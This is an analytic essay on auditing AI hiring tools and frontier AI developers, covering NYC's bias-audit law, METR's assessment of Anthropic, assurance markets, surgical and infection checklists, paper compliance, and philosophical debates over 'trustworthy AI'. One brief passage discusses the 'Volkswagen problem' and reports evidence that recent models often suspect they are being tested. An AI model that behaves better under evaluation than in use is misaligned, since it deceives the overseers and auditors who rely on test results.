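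Even published audits did little for job seekers. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their unsuccessful searches, and none of the audits they did find explained the figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless a different law requires it. Applicants also can't tell whether another process would be less biased, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

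New York regulates employers in the city but has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Those companies usually hold the model and the training data, and neither the employer nor the auditor it hires normally gets to see them. Without that access, an auditor can calculate that Black women score lower but can't find out why.

Defenders of the law can fairly say that it got some employers to measure outcomes they had never looked at before. Wright and colleagues think this is how the law is most likely to do good, and the employer that stopped using the software is an example. However, the published audits don't show whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down. The researchers suggest applying the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and collecting the audits in one public database. They also suggest a minimum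 impact ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one. The first two changes seem clearly worthwhile. A minimum ratio would need to allow for small samples, or it would penalize employers for results that were due to chance.

### Who checks that employers comply?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is a weak basis for enforcement because applicants often don't know that software has scored them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

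In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached the department.

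The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's checks. The department had looked at the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one instance of non-compliance. The staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

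Nobody had established that all 17 potential violations were actual violations. Even so, the difference between the two teams' findings is large, and null compliance cannot explain it, because both teams were looking at material the companies had published. The department needed more competence and effort to use the information it already had.

### Auditing the developers of frontier AI

An auditor can at least list the ways a CV screener might go wrong, because it does only one job. That is much harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, carry out research and act on their own for hours. Developers also use these models internally before release, so an audit of the public product may come too late or miss the riskiest uses.

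The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, wants outsiders to audit AI companies as well as their models. Its main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), describes an audit in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and decides whether a model is safe enough. The proposal criticizes the current practice of developers checking their own work.

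The four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is close to current practice, with some outside testing and limited access. The highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. The levels are useful because they make auditors state how much they could have missed. Finding no serious problems after a year inside the company justifies more confidence than finding none in a two-week test through the public interface.

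AVERI has also had to consider its own independence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it had raised $7.5 million from donors including employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The paper also lists the insurer among its authors' affiliations. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but they also stand to gain if audits become compulsory.

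Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss what they call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed its diesel engines to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI developer could also make a model look safer in an evaluation than it is, which is one reason for auditors to examine the company's records and talk to its staff. More generally, audits rely on a system behaving the same way under test as in use, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds to the evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

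### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing so far to the kind of audit AVERI wants is METR's audit of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, had assessed Anthropic's work before, with less access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, and also had ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

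The autumn assessment went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find and fix problems. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

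METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

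Anthropic has a serious reason to keep the evidence confidential. If the danger is that AI research will go too fast, publishing the company's methods for speeding it up would make the danger worse. Financial auditors also see confidential accounts and publish little more than an opinion. But investors can rely on that opinion partly because accounting has detailed standards, regulators inspect the auditors, and courts can hold them liable. Frontier AI auditing has hardly any of these safeguards yet. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without making the evidence public.

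Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the reported terms, Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication and could demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or model architectures. For the November assessment, however, METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It would be better for readers if the narrower redaction terms governed future assessments.

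Even with the redactions, the assessment gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic alone. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it conceded that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

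The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than its observations of current ones, so it is hard to say how much METR influenced the decision.

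Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. METR may have had similar access, but it had less authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and the bank can't remove them. METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and it could criticise the company but not order it to do anything. Anthropic and other developers have pledged, in an agreement with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This makes it more embarrassing for them to refuse an auditor, but doesn't give auditors a right to enter.

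### A market for assurance

Few organisations could support a team like METR's at every provider of hiring software. Britain's Starmer government hopes a commercial market will provide assurance instead. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues that companies will adopt AI more readily if independent specialists can show them that it works. An employer with no data scientists could hire a firm to test three CV screeners, then buy the best one. Specialists who test dozens of systems would also learn about common faults, such as trouble with two-column CVs, sooner than any single customer.

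The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to adopting AI. The projection comes from a government that wanted the industry to grow. Firms that independently assess other companies' systems made up a fairly small part of the market.

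The roadmap lists four obstacles. Buyers struggle to judge the quality of an assurance service, because the field has few agreed standards. Too few people have the necessary mix of technical, legal and ethical skills. Assurance firms often can't get the information they need from the companies they assess. Keeping the tools for testing AI up to date with the technology takes research that small firms may be unable to afford. The department preferred to start by working towards professional certification for individual assurers, similar to accountants' qualifications.

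A qualification for auditors would help with competence, but it would do less about the conflict of interest that arises because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. If buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a lenient one, a provider has an incentive to pick the cheaper, more lenient firm, and honest auditors may lose business.

Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people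 repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The auditors in this group became much more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

New York could try something similar by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking an impact ratio would be even easier than rechecking a pollution reading, since a second auditor needs only the same spreadsheet. However, the Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against. If a New York auditor accurately reported an impact ratio of 0.67 for hiring software, Local Law 144 would not require the employer to change anything.

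## When does a checklist change what people do?

An outside auditor may look at the CV screener once a year, but the provider's engineers and the employer's recruiters make decisions about it every week. A checklist is an easy way to influence those decisions. A team can use one without believing that ticking every box makes a system trustworthy, so checklists could be useful even if they are a bad theory of trust. The best evidence on whether they work comes from hospitals.

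### Surgery in eight hospitals, then in 101

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has nineteen items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour, and that nobody has left a sponge inside. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role.

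Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 after. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

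The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were counting complications. The checklist also seems to have done more than remind staff of its items. The researchers tracked six of the safety steps. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out.

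A much larger test followed in Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before and three months after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

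The list may still have had a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes the near-halving found in the earlier study. Ontario's patients also had less room to improve, since about a fifth of the procedures were eye operations and most patients went home the same day.

The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, wrote an editorial about the study, which The Hospitalist summarized under the title *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. That doubt is reasonable. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. The checklist may not be the reason, because staff may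 skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. The eight original hospitals had a local project leader, support from management, information about their own weak points and visits from the researchers. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies with large effects had also combined a checklist with extensive team training, or used a much longer list that covered the whole hospital stay.

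Later results fit this pattern fairly well. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in a random order across surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) describes a voluntary twelve-part programme for South Carolina's hospitals, based on the view that surgical teams have to change their behaviour for the list to work. In the fourteen hospitals that completed it, deaths within thirty days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, while the rate in the state's other hospitals did not improve. But the hospitals chose whether to take part, and keener ones might have improved without the programme. The title of a 2016 review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, describes the evidence as a whole reasonably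 well.

### Infections in Michigan and England

The other famous medical checklist has only five items. It covers central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart and that can let bacteria into the blood. Doctors should wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, preferably insert the line below the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needs.

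More than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan joined a programme built around these steps. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 after eighteen months. Units reported their own rates and could have manipulated them, but deaths in participating hospitals also fell relative to those in hospitals outside the programme.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) attributes much of the success in reducing infections in Michigan intensive care units to social changes around the checklist, and calls the popular story that a simple checklist was responsible a myth. Hospital units joined partly because others had. At workshops and on regular conference calls, their staff heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with an infected line. Doctors and nurses who had considered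 these infections a normal part of intensive care came to see them as preventable. Each unit received its own infection rate alongside the anonymous rates of the others.

The programme also changed who could give orders. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line and was supposed to stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step. Some doctors feared looking stupid, and some nurses feared being shouted at. The programme's leaders told nurses to call them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse called, but several said that threatening to call worked very well. When a unit did not send in its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.

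This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Two of its five authors had helped run the programme, and the team worked it out afterwards from the leaders' recollections and general social theory, without having watched any of the units.

Researchers did watch when England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011. English units reached an infection rate of 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But units still waiting to join the programme improved as fast as those already in it, so it is unclear whether the programme added anything. England had been working on these infections for years, and the first group of units started at 3.7, less than half Michigan's initial rate.

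Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing nineteen intensive care units, seventeen of which were in the Matching Michigan programme. One of these seventeen transformed its practice, five strengthened work they had already begun, and eleven changed little. Staff in only eight units recognised that they were meant to use the checklist while inserting a central line, rather than fill it in afterwards, and staff in only two consistently used it that way. Many staff saw the programme as another government demand for numbers. A senior nurse described hospital executives chasing missing data until the staff went "back to just tick boxing".

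In the unit that changed most, staff learned from the data that their infection rate was far higher than they had expected. A young consultant then asked senior nurses to observe insertions and interrupt when they saw a mistake, even when a consultant was doing the procedure. In another unit, which had access to the same list, a junior doctor admitted inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the supervising consultant did it that way.

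### What carries over to AI

CV screening has some of the conditions that helped in hospitals, but not all of them.

| What helped in hospitals | How far it applies to CV screening |
|---|---|
| Staff knew which steps prevented harm | Testing unusual CV layouts is a step of this kind, but nobody has a proven procedure for making a ranking fair |
| Results appeared quickly | An infection appears within days, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked |
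| A second person could stop the procedure | A provider could let a tester block a release, and an employer could let a recruiter suspend the ranking |
| Units compared their results | Competing providers have little reason to share their error rates, though employers could compare theirs |
| Everyone wanted the same result | A doctor does not want an infected patient, but a provider may profit from software that treats applicants badly |

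A provider can change the third condition immediately by giving the tester that power. The second is much harder to change, because an employer would have to interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants to find out who the software was missing.

Structural engineering may offer a better model for checklist items that have no proven procedure. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed what could go wrong, including risks that nobody could have listed in advance. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, recommend this model for AI ethics but acknowledge that there is little research on whether it works in engineering, partly because projects take so long and rarely repeat the same steps.

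### What AI practitioners wanted and feared

Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from twelve technology companies. They began with fourteen interviews, drafted a list, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. The study predates the spread of generative AI, but the problems it describes mostly concern how companies work.

The practitioners said that fairness depended on a few committed individuals. Problems came to light because an engineer happened to notice them, or because two colleagues met in a hallway. People who raised such problems risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and junior staff also worried about their careers. One practitioner described being "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to speak up.

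Many participants therefore liked the idea of a checklist, which would give them questions to ask and make raising a concern part of the job. One wanted everybody to have a "big red button", a term from software security, that they could press without being seen as a troublemaker. Another explained that when a team runs short of time, it first drops whatever isn't an official process, even if everyone cares about it.

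They wanted the list to fit the way they already worked, with items at moments when the team paused anyway. Evidence from aviation supports this request. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that manufacturers had written many of the checklists and airlines had rarely adapted them. Pilots skipped items they thought redundant, or combined several, and sometimes missed an important one.

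The practitioners thought it would be especially difficult to consult the people a system might affect and to monitor fairness after launch. Most said they lacked the resources or methods for consultation. Their teams often monitored speed and revenue after launch, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. Madaio and colleagues kept both kinds of item in the checklist. For a CV screener, those items would involve consulting applicants and checking whom the software rejects.

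Several participants also feared that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One said that a list with numbers to meet would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". Instead of thresholds, the final version has prompts, such as one to scrutinise the plan for harms to different groups. Prompts are harder to game but also harder to check, because an inspector can't easily tell a serious discussion from a brief one.

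The study shows what practitioners thought would help, but it did not test whether teams that used the list built fairer systems. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of tools for responsible AI, including playbooks, software and documentation methods. Most evaluations looked at whether people found a tool usable, and few looked at whether it changed what they built.

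Later work by the same group suggests why a general list may do little by itself. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) describes gaps between how designers intended fairness tools to work and how companies used them, partly because of organisational factors. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, since a list written for every kind of system may be too general to use for any of them. For example, a provider of hiring software would have to turn "scrutinise the dataset" into something like "compare the careers of past hires with those of today's applicants".

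The pressure for speed was still there in the 2025 interviews by McCormack and colleagues, where thirteen of fifteen participants said companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Six mentioned a lack of time or resources for finding and reducing bias. Three described new AI councils or steering committees, which could give a checklist the official standing the earlier participants wanted. However, the researchers did not observe anyone using a checklist.

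### How paper compliance arises

Paper compliance means documenting that a requirement has been met without making the change in conduct it was meant to bring about. It can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the provider's fairness checklist includes the item "the team has considered effects on different groups of applicants". A compliance officer fills in the form the evening before launch, remembers a short conversation about older applicants and ticks the box. The tick is accurate, but the checklist has not changed the software.

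The British accounting scholar Michael Power described the wider pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's controls over the work, and organisations learn to produce controls that are easy to inspect. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, as the compliance officer did. Or the audit may take over the work, so that people do whatever will look good in it. Engineers might, for example, test every CV layout named in the checklist and not think to try others.

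Paper compliance can also change what the law means in practice. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to US civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not clearly define compliance. Employers created policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as signs of compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether they worked.

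The AI Act gives companies a similar opportunity, since much of what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice will depend on what providers do and on standards that industry experts help write. Regulators could avoid the judges' mistake by using known errors to test a complaint procedure, rather than treating its existence as enough.

Organisational structures can change outcomes, though. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity measures at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The largest gains followed when workplaces made particular people or committees responsible for progress. The comparison was not an experiment, but it supports putting a name next to each item on a checklist.

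Rewards can distort even a sound measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when governments use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Suppose the CV screener misreads 12 of 400 CVs and issues a warning for 10 of them, a warning rate of 2.5%. Managers want fewer misread CVs, so they offer the engineers a bonus for getting the rate below 1%. The engineers can repair the file converter, which is slow, or make the warning less sensitive, which takes five minutes. If they make it less sensitive and only 3 CVs now trigger it, the rate falls to 0.75% and they get their bonus, but the software still misreads 12 CVs and alerts staff to fewer of them.

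The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, made the more serious accusation of ethics washing, which means using talk about ethics to improve an industry's image or delay regulation. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article from April 2019, he wrote that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry was heavily represented. He had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens by governments. Under pressure from other members, the group dropped the phrase and called these uses "critical concerns". Metzinger thought industry had promoted the idea of trustworthy AI as a marketing story.

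Metzinger's account is first-hand, and the softer wording did appear in the final text. Yet he also considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time. The charge that ethics would substitute for law is weaker now that the AI Act has turned several of the requirements into legal duties and, since February 2025, banned social scoring, though the Act does not cover military AI. The group's self-assessment list, ALTAI, remains voluntary, and a company can advertise that it has completed the list without publishing its answers.

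### The defence of checklists

People forget obvious things, particularly when they are busy. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83% after the hospitals adopted a checklist, although the surgeons already knew that antibiotics prevent infections. Engineers who build file converters also know that some CVs have two columns, but one line on a list could have reminded the provider to test them before the converter dropped ten years of work experience from Applicant 212's CV. That test is worth including even if critics are right that a checklist can't capture everything important about trust.

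A checklist also sets a minimum standard. At one hospital in the study by Haynes and colleagues, staff assessed and recorded the state of patients' airways before anaesthesia in 0.5% of cases without the list and 94% with it, though some of that increase may be better record-keeping. A minimum standard helps most where practice is worst, and many small AI providers have no safety specialist to set one. The usual objection is that companies stop once they have met the minimum. This is a real drawback for providers that would otherwise have done more, but providers that would have done nothing still have to meet the minimum.

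The strongest argument for a checklist is that it can shift power inside an organisation. The five steps for central lines had good scientific support, so a nurse in Michigan who objected could cite the evidence and the programme instead of personal opinion. In the English units that strengthened their existing work, local leaders used the national programme to ask for resources and persuade reluctant colleagues. A junior tester at the provider might similarly find it easier to say "item 14 isn't done" than "I think this product is unfair". This works only if somebody senior will back the tester. Otherwise the list gives junior staff a duty to object without reducing the risk to their careers.

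Finally, a completed list makes breaches easier to prove. If nobody had to test different CV layouts, the provider can say that the problem never occurred to anyone. If a named manager signed a statement that the team had tested ten layouts, and the records contain no such tests, a regulator or customer has evidence that the statement was false. Dixon-Woods and colleagues noticed this effect in Michigan, where the checklist left a visible trace of what each doctor had done. But they also point out that following the list gave doctors their safest defence if someone later challenged their care. A provider can use a completed checklist in the same way, even when the harm came from something that was not on the list. Whether the record helps the applicant or the provider therefore depends on how specific the items are. "Considered different CV formats" is almost impossible to disprove, while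 somebody can check "ran fifty two-column CVs through version 4.3 and compared the extracted text with the originals".

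## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only the people behind it?

Governments, standards bodies and auditors write as though an AI system, such as one that screens CVs, could be trustworthy. Many philosophers of trust think that only people can be, or at most people and their organisations. If they are right, even good tests of the software can't show that it is trustworthy, and an assessor would have to examine the people or organisations behind it instead.

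### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the dispute goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and can also trust the shopkeeper to want customers to be safe.

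As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She analysed it as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something valuable. The trusted person usually has some discretion over how to look after it, within limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even with the best intentions. In the hiring example, an applicant entrusts the employer with a CV in order to be considered for a job. An employer that also used the CV to train a new model, without asking, would overstep its discretion in the same way.

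Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, based trust on commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and shares the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, nobody has grounds to feel betrayed. But if the two have agreed to eat together, the colleague owes an apology. Distrusting someone means believing they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

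People rely on many things that they have no reason either to trust or to distrust. Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* gives the example of a tent. Campers whose tent leaks should not resent the tent, though they might resent the person who promised to mend it.

Whether accountability can make a provider more trustworthy depends on whether trust requires goodwill or commitment. Nancy Potter, a philosopher who treats trustworthiness as a virtue, described a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If trust requires goodwill, the women can rely on him but not trust him. On this view, the threat of a fine could likewise make a software provider test its software on two-column CVs, and so make it more reliable, without making it more trustworthy. On Hawley's account, a provider that has committed to testing its software, and does so,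 deserves trust whatever its motive.

Hawley's account is much easier for an assessor to use than one based on a provider's goodwill, which nobody can inspect. Contracts, published policies and declarations of conformity record what the provider has committed to do.

### The case against "trustworthy AI"

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used distinctions like these against the European guidelines. The expert group had applied the idea of trustworthiness to the technology, to the people and organisations behind it, and to the wider social and technical systems in which it operates. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology. The argument runs roughly as follows:

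1. People who trust someone to do something are confident that the person will do it, believe the person is competent, and are vulnerable if the person fails.
2. People can have the same attitudes towards a lift or a computer, which they merely rely on, so trust must involve something more.
3. The difference is that a trusted person can betray them. This is possible only if the person can act out of goodwill, or can make a moral commitment and take the blame for breaking it.
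4. AI systems can meet the conditions in step 1, but they feel no goodwill and cannot bear moral responsibility.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, and the systems cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan supports step 3 with an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani. A man whose self-driving car has a robot chauffeur needs to get his wife to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light. The man feels let down, yet Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its programming did not allow it to do otherwise.

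Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group, reached the same conclusion in 2019 when he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". If he and Ryan are right, it is also a mistake to call a system untrustworthy. An inspector could call a CV screener unreliable for dropping ten years of work experience, but not untrustworthy.

Most of the disagreement is about steps 2 and 3. Some theorists hold that trust is just a reasoned prediction that someone will do something, in which case people can trust software. Ryan replies that this is reliance, not trust. Examples cannot easily settle the matter because the two sides disagree about which ones involve trust. The argument therefore shows that AI cannot be trustworthy in one important sense of the word, but not that standards bodies use the word in that sense. The ISO/IEC definition, for example, requires only that something can verifiably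 meet people's expectations.

Step 4 is easier to defend for a CV screener than for some newer systems. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks. AI agents that pursue goals for hours at a time have since become common. It is less obvious that these agents have nothing like a motive, though pursuing a goal is different from caring about the people who depend on the result.

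Ryan also objects on practical grounds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Some writers have argued that nobody controls a learning system well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that a carmaker should not be able to escape responsibility for a crash by blaming its car's decisions, and the same surely applies to a provider of hiring software. But the paper gives no evidence for the empirical claim that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes it easier to escape blame. The EU's AI Act is some evidence against that claim, because it names the promotion of trustworthy AI among its purposes and still places its duties on organisations such as providers and deployers.

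Ryan recommends talking about "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", while working to make the organisations behind it trustworthy. This would remove some confusion, but "reliable" covers less than the official lists do. For example, a system that always ranks women below equally good men is reliable in the ordinary sense, even though nobody should want to use it.

### Obligations without motives

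In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend the opposite view, that an AI system can itself be trustworthy. They think that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system has obligations because it has a function. Similarly, a heart should work in a certain way because its function is to pump blood, even though it has no motives. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to perform its function in the way it is supposed to, under normal conditions.

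A system's function can come from its designer's intentions or from the history of things like it. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives cut things. When the two sources conflict, history takes priority. Suppose a company deliberately designs a tumour detector that cannot recognise the most common tumours. The detector works as designed, but it is not trustworthy, because tumour detectors exist to find tumours. Software that can read only one-column CVs would be untrustworthy for the same reason, even if its designer never meant it to read any others.

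The two philosophers developed this account partly because the official lists include no underlying reason for their contents. Without one, it is unclear why explainability belongs on a list or whether transparency should be added, and a list that fits familiar systems might be wrong for new ones. They propose that a property belongs on the list for a particular kind of system if the system needs it to fulfil its function, so different uses would have different lists. Software that scores credit applications should be explainable, because people need to know why they were refused and how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not need to explain its workings to patients, who could not follow them anyway.

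The most serious objection concerns systems with a bad or narrow function. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup each pointed to YouTube's recommendation software, which might fulfil its function of keeping people watching by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out murders. Moral rules govern whether and how people should use such software, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

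That reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what governments wanted from the lists. Employers buy CV screeners largely to save time. If that explains why screeners exist, their function is to shorten the pile of CVs. A screener that quickly finds thirty acceptable candidates would then fulfil its function even if it ruins Applicant 212's chances. Fairness would become an obligation only if it helped explain why employers keep using screeners. A law that drove unfair screeners off the market could make fairness part of that explanation, but then the standard would come from the legislators.

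Kelp and Simion also dispute the idea that software cannot betray anyone. They distinguish predicting that something will happen from expecting it because it ought to happen. People both predict that a tumour detector will find tumours and think that it ought to, so perhaps its failure is more than a disappointment. They add that drivers talk about trusting their own cars and distrusting a neighbour's run-down one, but this is rather weak evidence, since drivers also talk about loving their cars.

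Another argument is that patients who distrust AI may miss better diagnoses, so a good theory should explain how trusting it can be rational. But strong test results already give patients a reason to use a diagnostic system, whether their attitude counts as trust or reliance.

### One kind of trust for people and another for AI

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the question of what the idea of trustworthy AI is useful for, and argues that it is needed because reliability leaves out too much. For example, software that detects skin cancer can match or beat doctors in tests, yet some programs work significantly worse on dark skin. Developers choose the training images and the categories, and those choices affect who suffers from the mistakes. The word "trustworthy" lets people discuss these ethical choices together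 with accuracy.

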